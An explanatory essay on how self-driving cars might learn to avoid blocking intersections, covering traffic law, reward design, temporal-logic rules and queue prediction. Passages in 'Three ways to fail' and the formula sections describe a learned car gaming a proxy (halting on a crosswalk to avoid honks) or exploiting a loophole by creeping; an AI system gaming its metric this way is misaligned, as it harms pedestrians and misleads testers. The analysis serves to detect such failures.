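# How a self-driving car could learn not to block intersections: honking, delay and unwritten expectations

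## The blocked intersection and how a car can learn

A driver blocks an intersection by entering it without enough free road on the far side to get out. Americans call this "blocking the box", after the painted grid that marks some crossings, and many places forbid it by law. A self-driving car has to avoid it too, but the law gives only the core of the rule. It leaves open how much room is enough, how sure the car should be that the room will still be there a few seconds later, and when the people around the car expect it to go anyway. Human drivers learn these things from experience, partly by honking at each other. A car might learn them in a similar way, or it might learn something else from the same experience.

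### One green light

Suppose a car heading east approaches the intersection of two busy streets. Its light is green, and the queue on the far side is long but creeping forward. The vehicle in front crosses and stops with its rear bumper a metre past the crosswalk. This leaves only a metre of *exit space*, the free road just beyond the intersection in the lane the car will leave by. The car follows anyway, as if the queue were about to move again, but the queue stays still. The light turns amber, then red, and the northbound street gets its green while the car is blocking its lanes. The car is now *stranded*, meaning stopped inside the intersection, for lack of exit space, when cross traffic gets its green. The first northbound driver can't move, so neither can the nine behind. Someone gives a long honk. By the time the eastbound queue moves and the car gets out, half the northbound green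 has gone.

The mistake came perhaps twenty seconds before anyone suffered from it. At the stop line the light was green, and entering cost nobody anything.

Drivers often block intersections, at least in some places. Guin, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Operational Evaluation of Do Not Block the Box Campaigns in Georgia*, filmed congested intersections around Atlanta before and after the state put up signs and road markings against blocking. They measured what share of the drivers who had a chance to block did so. The overall share was at least 55% wherever they had enough data, and at one intersection, before the signs, 112 of 130 drivers blocked. Traffic managers had picked these sites because blocking was bad there, so the figures don't represent drivers in general. The signs and markings, which came without tickets, made no reliable difference. Some blocking did no harm, because at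 some large intersections the cross traffic steered around the stopped car.

The same team simulated an intersection where a six-lane main road crosses a four-lane side street, and varied the share of main-road drivers willing to block it. At 40% to 60%, the side street lost between 60% and 100% of an hour's normal capacity. At the highest settings, the average delay in the worst quarter of an hour was close to an hour per vehicle. Reducing the share from the middle of the range to under 20% restored much of the flow, so a car that blocks less often helps even if it still blocks sometimes. Guin and colleagues also noticed that when one driver entered the intersection, several behind tended to follow, and they built this into the model. A car that waits at the line prevents this in its own lane.

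### Four corners of a block

On a city block where the one-way streets run clockwise, traffic goes east along the north side, south down the east side, west along the south side and north up the west side. If an eastbound car is stranded at the northwest corner because the north side is full, it blocks the northbound traffic on the west side, which backs up until that street is full too. The next northbound driver to enter the southwest corner gets stuck there and blocks the westbound traffic on the south side. The south side fills and a westbound driver gets stuck at the southeast corner, then the east side fills and a southbound driver gets stuck at the northeast corner. That last car blocks the queue on the north side that the first car is waiting behind.

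No car in the ring can move until another one does, even on a green light. This is *gridlock*, a standstill in which queues round a loop of streets each block the intersection the next one needs. The westbound driver at the southeast corner could have prevented it by staying behind the stop line. The east side could then have drained on its next green, assuming the road further south was clear. That would have made room for the car at the northeast corner, then let the north side drain, and so on round the block.

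In simulations of rush hour in eight cities, Elmegreen and Gokmen (2024), in *Gridlock Models with the IBM Mega Traffic Simulator*, found that gridlock generally began at intersections, however much road space the network had. They measured gridlock by the share of cars moving at less than 30% of the local road speed, which is a looser test than a closed ring of full streets. Such rings did appear in a simulation of Dallas traffic, *Experiences with a simplified microsimulation for the Dallas/Fort Worth area*, but they do not occur in this strict form on real roads, because drivers pull out into the oncoming lane or take another route. Trams can do neither, and in *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* (2026), a queue that spills back from a full exit road into the intersection holds them up along with the crossing cars.

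### From sensors to a decision

A self-driving car has to perceive what is around it, predict what will happen next and plan a path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the sensors on the company's driverless taxis. Lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. An earlier Waymo page (2024) also lists external audio receivers, so the cars at least have the equipment to pick up a horn. The software then predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

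At the stop line, perceiving means finding the rear bumper of the last vehicle in the exit lane, which a van may be hiding. Predicting means estimating whether that vehicle will have moved by the time the car arrives. Planning means deciding whether to go or wait. Predicting is the hard part because the decision depends on how much space there will be in five seconds.

How the software represents the scene also matters. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that a hand-written record of a nearby vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on, and that Waymo instead has its model learn a representation from data. A learned representation might help with exit space, which a programmer listing the properties of vehicles could easily leave out because it is a property of the gap behind a vehicle.

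Some of this behavior could be built in rather than learned. Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In principle, such a layer could reject paths that end inside the intersection. But it would need a forecast of the queue to identify those paths, so it could apply the rule only as well as the car can predict the queue.

### Learning from reward

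Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents it as a loop between an *agent* (here, the driving software) and its *environment* (the road and everyone on it). At each step the agent has a *state*, its description of the situation. It chooses an *action* and gets a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The *policy* is the rule the car uses to choose an action in each situation, and is usually a trained neural network. The *reward function*, which somebody has to write, is the formula that scores each step of driving.

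In driving research, the state often consists of each vehicle's position, speed and heading, and the actions are acceleration and steering, as in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026). A program can calculate the current exit space from the vehicles' positions, but not how many seconds of green remain or whether a queue round the next bend has started to move. If two situations have identical states, a fixed policy treats them the same way, even when one ends with a stranded car.

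The agent's aim is to make the total of its rewards as large as possible. That total, counted from step *t* onwards, is the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they come. When γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

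The choice of the discount factor γ can by itself determine whether the car learns to wait. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. If the harm begins twenty seconds after the car crosses the stop line, or 200 steps later, the penalty is multiplied by 0.95 to the power of 200, which is about 0.00004. A car trained this way would have practically no reason to wait. With γ = 0.99 the penalty keeps about 13% of its weight, and with γ = 0.999 about 82%.

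Even with a far-sighted setting, the car must still work out which earlier action caused a later reward or penalty, a problem called *credit assignment*. It took about 200 actions in those twenty seconds. Most of them amounted to staying still, and the horn sounded during one of those. Many methods address this problem by estimating the value of an action, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines as the reward to expect from taking it and following the policy afterwards. If the estimates are good and entering tends to end badly, "enter" will have a lower value than "wait" at the stop line, so the car can choose to wait without first hearing a horn.

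The reward function determines what counts as ending badly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the terms researchers have used in reward functions into categories that include safety, reaching the goal, comfort and compliance with rules. One term is a small bonus for every timestep without a collision. A car stranded in the intersection would keep collecting that bonus as long as it avoided a collision.

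Very little of this learning has to happen on the street. Waymo describes an inner loop, in which the software practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties, and an outer loop that starts from real driving. In the outer loop, an automated critic flags poor behaviour, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the revised software goes out to the cars after testing. If training works this way, a honk can change the software only later, and only if a record of it reaches the people or programs that do the training.

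### Laws, norms and sanctions

A *law* is a rule that a public authority has laid down and can punish people for breaking. A *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds by showing disapproval of those who depart from it. A *sanction* is an act that expresses this disapproval and is unpleasant to receive, such as an angry honk. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) use honking as their main illustration in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. They suggest that a honk stings partly because of the sound, but mostly because drivers share an understanding that it is a reproach. They also grant that drivers honk to warn of danger, and that people can disagree about whether a given honk was a warning or a reproach.

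Their formal definition gives any driver within horn range an opportunity to sanction, and counts silence as approval. This simplifies the mathematics, but it seems generous at a blocked intersection, where the silent northbound drivers may be resigned, polite or distracted by their phones.

A norm is also different from a habit. The Atlanta counts show that most drivers at those crossings blocked them, but not what drivers thought of one another for doing it. A driver can enter the box and still honk at the next person who does. Sanctions also don't always back the law. When a car stops at a green light because the exit lane is full, the driver behind, who can see the green but not the queue, may honk. That honk is a sanction that pushes the car towards blocking the intersection, which the law forbids.

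### Where the feedback could come from

Horns are the most obvious source of feedback, and the closest to how people learn. A car could also learn from the delay it causes, even when no one complains. With good sensors, it could estimate this in *vehicle-seconds of delay*, the number of vehicles held up multiplied by the seconds each one loses. If ten drivers lose fifteen seconds each, the delay is 150 vehicle-seconds.

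Recorded human driving is plentiful, and Waymo says it once relied heavily on such data, though its driverless mileage now far exceeds it. But human driving may be a poor example here, because a program that copied the drivers in the Atlanta videos would learn to block intersections. An *intervention*, in which a human takes over from the car or corrects it while it drives, is a much clearer signal, but it requires a human who is watching. The operator can also learn from complaints, and Waymo says feedback from riders and communities helps it identify possible improvements. Unlike a honk, a complaint can explain what was wrong, but it arrives late and only from people who take the time to write.

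### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is that the car keeps blocking intersections. Its reward function may have no term for other people's time, its discount factor may give too little weight to later consequences, or the human drivers it learned from may have blocked intersections too.

A car can also learn to be so cautious that it holds up everyone behind it. *DriveMind* (2025), a paper on reward design, compares its own method with older reward functions. Cars trained with rewards that only punished mistakes and gave nothing for progress ended up at close to zero speed, since a stationary car makes few mistakes. A richer function also rewarded smooth forward driving, but its safety penalties were so large that the cars were often still overcautious. Caution can cause even longer delays at some intersections. Guin and colleagues saw places where a free-flowing stream of turning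 cars kept filling the exit lanes, so drivers waiting at the light had nowhere to go when it turned green. A car that insisted on a clear exit there might sit through one green light after another.

The remaining failure is harder to spot because the car appears to have learned. It comes from training on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity, such as the number of honks, used in place of what is really wanted. Suppose the training penalises only honks, and the exit lane has room for half a car. The car could learn to pull far enough forward to clear the cross traffic's lanes, leaving its tail across the far crosswalk. The northbound drivers can then pass, so they don't honk. Pedestrians, whose safety is one reason the City of New York gives for its campaign against blocking, now have to walk round the car into the traffic, but they can't honk. The honk count falls, and anyone who watched only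 that number would think the training had succeeded. To catch the fault, a tester would have to put the car at a crossing with no cars on the side street and a crowd at the kerb, and see whether it still waits.

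## What the law requires and what drivers expect

Many places have laws against blocking an intersection. The rules in California, New York, Britain and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, are roughly the same, and a green light is not an excuse under any of them. But their wording differs enough that a car copying one driver's crossing exactly could obey one rule and break another.

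### Four versions of the rule

California's version is section 22526 of its Vehicle Code, the Anti-Gridlock Act of 1987. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 912* (2016) reprints the rule, under which a driver may not enter an intersection or a marked crosswalk without "sufficient space on the other side" for the vehicle. Space is sufficient if the vehicle won't obstruct other vehicles coming through from either side. The bill proposed only minor wording changes, and Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22526* shows the same rule in force in July 2026. The California DMV teaches the rule to learners when explaining green lights. Read literally, the section concerns road conditions at the moment the driver enters.

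New York's rule, Section 1175 of the state's traffic law, is narrower. It applies only when traffic "is stopped on the opposite side" of the intersection (New York State Senate, *Obstructing traffic at intersection*, 2014). A driver must then have adequate space on that side before entering.

In *People v Horowitz*, Judge Harberson (2004) dismissed a charge against a driver who had blocked an intersection, because the traffic ahead was still moving, not "stopped", when he entered. Robert Horowitz was driving through Watertown, New York, in a queue moving at about five miles an hour, and followed it into the intersection on a green light. A traffic light a quarter of a mile ahead then turned red and the queue stopped, leaving him in the intersection for the last minute of his green light and all of the cross street's. The police officer who ticketed him argued that a reasonable driver would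 have seen from the slow pace that the queue might stop. The judge reasoned that if the law covered traffic that merely might stop, it would also apply to drivers held up by an accident or a passing emergency vehicle. Under this reading, a driver can end up blocking an intersection without breaking the law, but the ruling came from a single city court, and another court might read the section differently.

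His defence would fail in Britain. A British *box junction* is an area of road, usually at an intersection, painted with a yellow criss-cross grid. Under the regulations in *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, a driver must not enter it "so that the vehicle has to stop" inside because of stationary vehicles. *Think inside the box* (2020), a guide on the website Roads.org.uk, explains that a driver who follows moving traffic into the box breaks this rule only if they then have to stop there. The Highway Code's *Box junctions*, the official advice to drivers, is stricter than the regulations and forbids entering until the exit is clear.

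The Vienna Convention instead bases its rule on probability. A driver must not enter an intersection if traffic is so dense that he "will probably be obliged to stop" there and obstruct cross traffic.

Suppose that on two consecutive days a car does what Horowitz did, following a slow queue into the intersection before there is room on the far side. The car can see the same things from the stop line on both days. On Monday the queue keeps moving and the car gets across without stopping. On Tuesday a light further on turns red and the car gets stuck in the intersection.

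| Rule | Monday: the queue keeps moving | Tuesday: the queue stops |
|---|---|---|
| California | Unlawful, on a literal reading | Unlawful |
| New York | Lawful | Lawful, as Harberson ruled |
| British box junction | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Vienna Convention | Depends how likely a stop was | The same answer as on Monday |

Training a car on recorded crossings would require different records for each rule. For the British rule, it's almost enough to film the box and note which cars stopped in it. The California rule requires measuring the exit space as each car went in, and the New York rule requires noting whether the traffic beyond was moving. For the Vienna rule, someone has to estimate how likely a stop looked at the time, because cameras don't record that.

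The luck involved in the British rule, which may seem unfair to a single driver, averages out for a learning car over thousands of crossings. If the car is penalised each time it has to stop in the box, its average penalty for entering rises with the chance of a stop. It would therefore learn a rule about probability, much like the Vienna one, but with a threshold set by the size of the penalty. If the penalty for stopping in the box were ten times the penalty for waiting for the next green, the car would do best to enter only when the chance of a stop was below 10%. The treaty's word "probably" ordinarily means more likely than not, so a driver who followed the treaty literally could enter with a 40% chance of blocking the cross street.

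### How much room is enough

None of these texts contains a measurement. California requires "sufficient" space and New York requires "adequate" space. A car 4.8 metres long needs more than 4.8 metres of space, because its driver has to leave a gap to the bumper ahead. The size of that gap is a matter of custom, and some drivers leave one metre while others leave three.

It also matters where the required space beyond the intersection begins. The British regulations treat a vehicle as stopped in the box if any part of it is inside, so ten centimetres of rear bumper over the yellow paint is enough, even if nobody wanted to get past. California's test includes obstruction, but only of vehicles, which leaves some doubt about a car that clears the cross traffic's lanes and stops with its tail over the far crosswalk. It has entered a crosswalk without room on the other side, which looks like a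 violation, but the people it obstructs are on foot. A self-driving car penalised only for obstructing vehicles could learn to stop on crosswalks, as could one trained to avoid honks. *Obstructing Traffic Violation in NYC*, a law firm's guide, takes New York's rule to require room beyond the far crosswalk, although section 1175 mentions only the opposite side of the intersection.

The space also has to be in the exit lane the driver intended to use. British drivers have appealed against fines by arguing that, although their own lane was full, they could have moved into an empty one beside it. An adjudicator once accepted this argument, but according to *Think inside the box* later ones have repeatedly refused to follow that decision. It is hard to know what a human driver intended, but a self-driving car plans its path in advance, so a record of the plan would show which lane it was going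 to use.

### Waiting inside to turn

A car that learned never to stop inside an intersection would be following a stricter rule than the law requires. In Britain, where traffic keeps left, a driver turning right has to cross the oncoming lane. The regulations let that driver enter a box junction and wait there if they are held up by oncoming vehicles or by others waiting to turn right. They don't allow this when the driver is held up because the road they are turning into is full, or when the box is at a roundabout.

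The other texts are less clear about turning. New York's section includes the words "except when making a turn" in a sentence with too few commas, and *Obstructing Traffic Violation in NYC* reads them as exempting turning drivers altogether. A separate New York section forbids stopping within an intersection except when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic (Justia, *Stopping, Standing or Parking Prohibited in Specified Places*, 2020). The exception seems to cover a driver waiting for a gap. California forbids drivers to enter on a yellow light to make a turn unless there is sufficient space beyond the intersection. The clause doesn't mention waiting for oncoming cars, but a driver whose exit is clear meets the space requirement anyway. Under the Vienna Convention, a driver already inside the intersection may leave without waiting for a signal to proceed, provided this doesn't impede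 the traffic that now has the green.

Not all drivers know these exceptions. One reader of *Think inside the box* regularly waited in a box to turn, as the law allows, and often got honks and dirty looks for it. He pointed out that the road had a single approach lane, so waiting at the stop line would have blocked everyone behind him who wanted to go straight on. Official summaries don't always help. Reading Borough Council's *Yellow box junctions* says that drivers may not stop in the box at all except when turning right, which would make it an offence to stop for a pedestrian who runs into the road. Cardiff Council's *Box junctions* is closer to the Highway Code and says to enter when the exit is clear and there is enough space beyond.

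### Four cases at one crossing

A driver's action can be legal or illegal, and other drivers may or may not put up with it. All four combinations can happen at the same British box junction.

In the **lawful and expected** case, the queue beyond the intersection has stopped, and the light has been green for a while and will soon change. The car waits behind the line. When the cross traffic gets a green light, it drives through and nobody honks.

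A driver who waits at a newly green light because the exit lane is still full is obeying the law, but can anger the drivers behind. A reader of *Think inside the box* complained of being beeped at many times for waiting like this. Worse, he wrote, when the lights changed, cross traffic barged into the space he had been waiting for, leaving him back where he started with angrier drivers behind him.

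Drivers sometimes expect a car to do something unlawful. Suppose a self-driving car follows a moving queue into a yellow box. The vehicles ahead stop for five seconds while the car's rear wheels are still on the grid, then move off. The cross traffic has a red light throughout, so nobody loses any time. The car has still broken the rule, because it had to stop in the box behind stationary vehicles. But most drivers behind it would have been annoyed if it had waited. In Honest John's *What is the right thing to do in practice* (2019), a motoring advice column, a reader described a box 45.5 metres long near his home. He wrote that drivers ignored the rule there because large jams would build up if everyone waited for a clear exit.

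In the **unlawful and resented** case, the queue doesn't move again, and the car is still blocking the cross traffic's lanes when that traffic gets a green light. This is the stranded car described at the beginning, and somebody is honking.

Drivers honk at what they resent, which has little to do with what is unlawful. A car that learned from honks alone would stop blocking the cross street, which is what everyone wants. But it would also stop waiting at a fresh green light when the exit was full, and it would keep stopping briefly on the yellow grid because drivers tolerate it. To keep waiting lawfully at the green light, the car would have to learn that drivers behind it honk because it is waiting, while drivers to the side honk because it is blocking them.

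Honking in anger can be unlawful too. The Vienna Convention, as published by the United Nations, allows horns in built-up areas only as a warning to avoid an accident, and for no longer than necessary. So in a country that follows the treaty, a driver in town who gives a long honk to rebuke a stranded car for blocking the intersection is breaking a traffic rule.

Little is known about how often each of the four happens. Readers' comments come from people annoyed enough to write. *Think inside the box* also reports research by the RAC, a British motoring organisation, in which 80% of drivers said they had trouble crossing box junctions without stopping, and almost 15% said they had trouble at most of the boxes they met. These figures are self-reported and don't separate drivers who misjudge the queue from those who feel pushed into the box by the car behind. The Atlanta counts don't show whether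 anyone resented the blocking.

There is even less evidence on whether fines work. According to the same guide, London's transport authority was taking about £16 million a year in fines at box junctions around 2020. This suggests that many drivers were still stopping in the boxes years after London began to fine them, but the income doesn't show how many would have stopped there without the fines. The Atlanta signs came without tickets, so they don't show whether fines work either.

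California and New York have both made tickets easier to issue. In California, parking enforcement staff can treat a blocked intersection as a parking violation, while police can treat it as a stopping violation. New York City has had a parking version of the offence since July 2008, according to *Obstructing Traffic Violation in NYC*, and it puts no points on the driver's licence. A parking ticket is also easier to issue to a robotaxi, because it doesn't have to be handed to a driver.

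### The rule as a formula

Engineers who want a computer to check a traffic rule often write it in *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples that are nearly plain English: "always stay in lane", "eventually turn left". The symbol □ stands for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". In this notation the rule about exit space takes one line:

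$$\Box\,(\text{enter} \rightarrow s \ge \ell + g)$$

Here "enter" is true when the car's front bumper crosses the stop line, *s* is the exit space at that moment, *ℓ* is the length of the car and *g* is the gap it will leave to the vehicle ahead. The arrow means "if … then". The formula means that whenever the car enters, the exit space is at least the car's length plus the gap. A 4.8-metre car that leaves a 1.5-metre gap therefore needs at least 6.3 metres of exit space.

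Other researchers use much the same form. In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), every traffic rule limits the car's speed at the next step if some condition holds now. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits the work into *codification*, which turns the sentence into logic, and *concretization*, which fixes what each term means on a real road. Codification is quick here, but concretizing *s* and *g* is hard because the statutes give so little guidance on them.

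Measuring *s* requires a map as well as sensors. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) represents a map as a network of road segments, each with a length, so software can compute the distance along the road between two points. The exit space is then the distance from the far edge of the crossing to the rear bumper of the last vehicle in the exit lane.

A car that waited at the stop line forever and never entered the intersection would satisfy the formula, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The engineer has to add a second requirement, such as "eventually exit the intersection", to make the car drive through.

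A moving queue causes more trouble. Suppose the cars move at five miles an hour, about 2.2 metres a second, with 4 metres between bumpers, and the far edge of the far crosswalk is 20 metres past the stop line. Ordinarily, one car would cross the stop line every 4 seconds. Under the formula, each car must wait until the rear bumper of the car in front is 6.3 metres beyond the crosswalk, which puts that car's front bumper 31.1 metres past the stop line. Getting there takes 14 seconds at this speed, so a 30-second green would let three cars across instead of eight. At the 45.5-metre box that Honest John's reader described, each car would take about 25 seconds, which supports his point.

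The real loss would often be smaller. If the road beyond the intersection began to empty, the car in front would speed up and clear the crossing sooner. If a light further along lets only three cars through, the other five gain nothing by crossing early, since they would just wait on the far side. The formula does the most harm where the queue is slow but steady and nothing further on is about to stop it. In that traffic, nearly every driver breaks the formula and still gets across.

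One way to permit this is to write the rule about what happens afterwards, as the British regulations do:

$$\Box\,(\text{enter} \rightarrow (\text{moving}\ \mathrm{U}\ \text{clear}))$$

Once the car has entered, it must keep moving until it is clear of the intersection. A car following a queue now satisfies the rule as long as the queue keeps moving. The formula is still stricter than the law in one respect, because it counts a stop for a pedestrian as a breach. It also has a loophole, because a driver who sees the exit closing could avoid stopping by creeping across the box at one mile an hour. Readers of *Think inside the box* argued over whether this is legal, but a car scored by the formula would have an incentive to do so either way.

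The bigger drawback is that nobody can tell whether a car has satisfied this formula until the car has crossed. The formula works for grading a recorded crossing, but a car can't use it alone to decide whether to enter.

Exceptions bring a related difficulty. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts them in the "if" part of a rule, among the facts about the current situation. This works for an ambulance on a call, which the British regulations exempt when obeying the rule would hinder it, but it works badly for a driver turning right. If the condition were just "and the car is not turning right", a car could turn into a completely full road and still satisfy the formula. The British permission depends on what eventually stops the car inside the box, which may not have happened yet when the car is at the stop line.

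Existing formalisations of junction rules mostly deal with entering the intersection. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) considers the Highway Code's fourteen junction rules, numbered 170 to 183, and presents the first three, which cover matters such as giving way and waiting for a safe gap. The box junction rule, 174, is not among those three. A formula in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) describes, in order, the space a car occupies, the free road up to the intersection, and a free gap on the intersection big enough for the car. To forbid blocking, the formula would also need to include a free gap on the far side.

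A formula can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws in temporal logic and had a program search, in simulation, for situations in which a car would break them. The driving software they tested, Baidu's Apollo, broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the test cases ended in accidents. Where a law was vague, they had to choose numbers. For example, Chinese regulations let a car that has crossed the stop line continue on a yellow light but don't specify how promptly. Sun and colleagues required it to be moving within two time steps, and counted anything above 0.5 kilometres an hour as moving. A car creeping along at 0.6 would pass, although it would need two minutes to cross a 20-metre intersection.

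Sun and colleagues' formula for the green light is more worrying here. The regulation allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car near the stop line to be moving within two time steps, unless a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. A queue that fills the exit lane doesn't count as either, so a car that waits for exit space fails the test. An engineer who used these failures to correct the software would be training it to do what the impatient driver behind wants. An engineer who noticed the mistake could easily fix it by adding "and no traffic jam ahead" to the condition, since Sun and colleagues already provide a variable for that.

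The Vienna rule is harder to write down, because plain temporal logic has no symbol for "probably". An engineer could make *s* the predicted exit space when the car arrives, instead of the measured space, and add a limit on the risk that the prediction is wrong. The formula would then allow a car to follow a steadily moving queue but not one about to halt, provided the car could tell at the stop line which kind of queue was ahead.

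## Deciding at the stop line whether there will be room

A car at the stop line has to decide whether to enter before it knows if the queue ahead will move in time. It can estimate *p*, the probability of getting stuck in the intersection if it enters now, and weigh that risk against the downsides of waiting.

Suppose the car is first at the line and its light will stay green for a few more seconds. The exit space is one metre, but the car needs 6.3 metres, made up of its 4.8-metre length and the 1.5-metre gap it leaves, as in the earlier example. Beyond the intersection, thirteen vehicles fill the exit lane as far as the next traffic light, a hundred metres on. That light turned green twelve seconds ago.

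### What the car can see

The car can measure the exit space directly because it can see the last vehicle's rear bumper. It can also see the colour of its own light, and its map shows how far away the next light is. It may not be able to see the next light or count the thirteen vehicles, since each vehicle hides part of the one in front.

Recognising a queue is easier than predicting what it will do next. *GRAVA* (2026), a paper on driving software that can answer questions about a scene, gives an example in which a car approaches an intersection behind three or four queueing vehicles. The car is travelling at 3.8 metres a second and speeding up. The answer gives two possible explanations for this, that the queue is starting to move or that the car is merely getting closer to the stop line. The queue is also on the near side of the intersection, where the car can see it better than it could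 see one on the far side.

### When the queue will move

A queue starts moving from the front, one driver at a time. Measurements Bonneson collected in *Modeling Queued Driver Behavior at Signalized Junctions* suggest that each driver starts about one second after the driver ahead, and that the first driver takes an extra two seconds to react to the light. Each vehicle in a standing queue occupies about 7.6 metres of road, including the gap in front.

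The thirteenth vehicle should therefore start 15 seconds after the next light turns green. Moving the 5.3 metres needed to make enough room takes it another 2.3 seconds at the acceleration Bonneson measured for cars leaving a queue, initially about 2 metres per second squared. The space should therefore open about 17 seconds after the light changed, or 5 seconds from now. The self-driving car needs five to six seconds to cross and clear the far crosswalk, so if it sets off now, the space should open just as it arrives.

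Small errors in these figures matter when the car has only a few seconds to spare. Another study that Bonneson cites found a reaction time of 1.3 seconds per driver, which would delay the opening by about two seconds. Research described by Sasahara (2026) in *Calibrating Driver Behavior at Signalized Intersections* suggests that drivers looking at their phones could add another 1.5 seconds. If the car can't count the vehicles, it has to infer their number from the length of the queue. A US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) traffic study puts twenty queued cars in about 400 feet, or 6.1 metres each. At that spacing, the same hundred metres would hold sixteen cars, and the last would start three seconds later.

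A car further back in its queue also needs to know how many vehicles the next light will let through, because the cars ahead of it will take the first spaces. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American handbook, assumes that a lane discharges 1,900 cars per hour of green, or one every 1.9 seconds, after losing 2 seconds at the start. A 20-second green then lets nine cars through, not counting any that go on yellow. But Rahman, Moomen and Junaed (2025), in *Estimating HCM Default Parameters for Louisiana*, measured an average of 1,655 cars an hour at 51 intersections, and 1,537 in the slowest district. At those rates the same green lets through eight cars and seven cars respectively. If the exit lane starts out full, a self-driving car using the handbook's rate would therefore expect room for nine cars to enter, when the Louisiana average would make room for eight.

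### Turning the estimate into a probability

Let *T* be the time until there is enough room, and *C* the time until the cross traffic gets its green. The car is stranded if the room opens too late:

$$p = P(T > C)$$

Suppose the car's estimates of *T* follow a bell curve centred on 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. (Both the shape and the spread are invented.) If the car's light has 4 seconds of green left, and yellow and a short all-red period take another 5, then *C* is 9 seconds and *p* is about 0.02. With only 2 seconds of green left, *C* is 7 seconds and *p* is about 0.16, roughly seven times as high.

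A car could learn the spread of its errors from experience. In 1,000 crossings where it estimated *p* at about 0.05, it should expect to be stranded about 50 times. If it was stranded 150 times, its estimates are too optimistic. It can also learn from the times it waits, since it can usually see from the stop line whether the space opened before the cross traffic got its green. If another vehicle turns into the space first, though, the car won't know whether it would have got there in time.

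### The threshold

Write *W* for the cost of waiting for the next green and *S* for the cost of being stranded. If the car enters, it has a chance *p* of paying *S*, and otherwise it crosses at no cost. Its expected cost is *pS*. It should enter when this is less than the cost of waiting:

$$pS < W \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < \frac{W}{S}$$

Suppose that waiting causes 40 vehicle-seconds of delay and being stranded causes 600, mostly for the cross traffic. These figures are also invented, and the real ones would have to be measured separately. The threshold is 40/600, or about 0.07. At *p* = 0.02, the expected delay from entering is about 14 vehicle-seconds, so the car should go. At *p* = 0.16, it is about 95, so the car should wait.

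With the 2-second spread, the car can enter only if it expects space to open at least 3 seconds before the cross traffic gets a green light. If the spread were 4 seconds, the margin would have to be 6 seconds. A car that predicts queues badly therefore has to wait more often to keep the same level of risk.

If the car counts only its own time, however, it always enters, even when it is certain to block the cross street. Waiting at the line still delays it by 40 seconds, but being stranded adds no delay, because it would otherwise have been standing still farther back. *S* is therefore 0, and the expected delay from entering is zero whatever the value of *p*. If the car counted honks instead of delay, both *W* and *S* would change, and so would the threshold.

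The formula also compares only entering now with waiting for the next green. While the light is still green, the car can instead wait a moment and look again. Suppose *p* is 0.05, so that entering has an expected cost of 30. There is a 90% chance that the queue will visibly start to move within two seconds, which would reduce *p* to 0.01 and the expected cost of entering to 6. Otherwise *p* rises to 0.41, and the car should wait for the next green, at a cost of 40. With four cars behind it, waiting two seconds adds 10 vehicle-seconds of delay. The total expected cost of looking again is therefore 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 40, or about 19, which is lower than the cost of entering immediately even though *p* was already below the threshold.

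Read literally, California's rule still forbids the car from entering when there is only one metre of space at the exit, however small *p* is.

### When a truck hides the exit

If a tall truck in front of the car hides the exit lane, the car has to rely on what usually happens there. Suppose the exit lane is full on one in five green lights at this time of day, and that *p* is 0.5 when the lane is full and 0.01 when it is free. The car should then estimate *p* as 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.11. That is above the threshold, so it should wait, even though the exit is probably free. On a street where the lane is full on only one in twenty green lights, *p* would be about 0.03 and the car should follow the truck.

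The truck's movement gives only a little evidence. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on producing training data for driving software, gives an example in which a vehicle ahead brakes sharply. A queue might be building up, another vehicle might be merging, or something might be in the road, and the view past the vehicle doesn't show which. In another example, a truck is standing across an intersection, and the space it uncovers as it moves may contain another road user.

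A car can sometimes get a better view by moving. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to turn left across two lanes while objects blocked its view of the traffic. When the objects were 60 metres long, a car that could only wait or go collided in 37% of trials, compared with 7% for one that could also creep forward. A hand-written rule combined with creeping caused no collisions, but it took 29 seconds on average, compared with 16 for the learned version, and ran out of time more often. Creeping helps when the obstacle is to the side, but behind a truck it makes the view worse, so the car does better to hang back until the truck has cleared the intersection.

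### When the remaining green is unknown

Many traffic lights are *actuated*, which means they use detectors in or above the road and can end the green early when they sense a long enough gap between vehicles. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* reports experts' warnings that one slow truck can leave such a gap and cut the green short for everyone behind it. A car waiting at the stop line for room on the far side might do the same, depending on where the detectors are.

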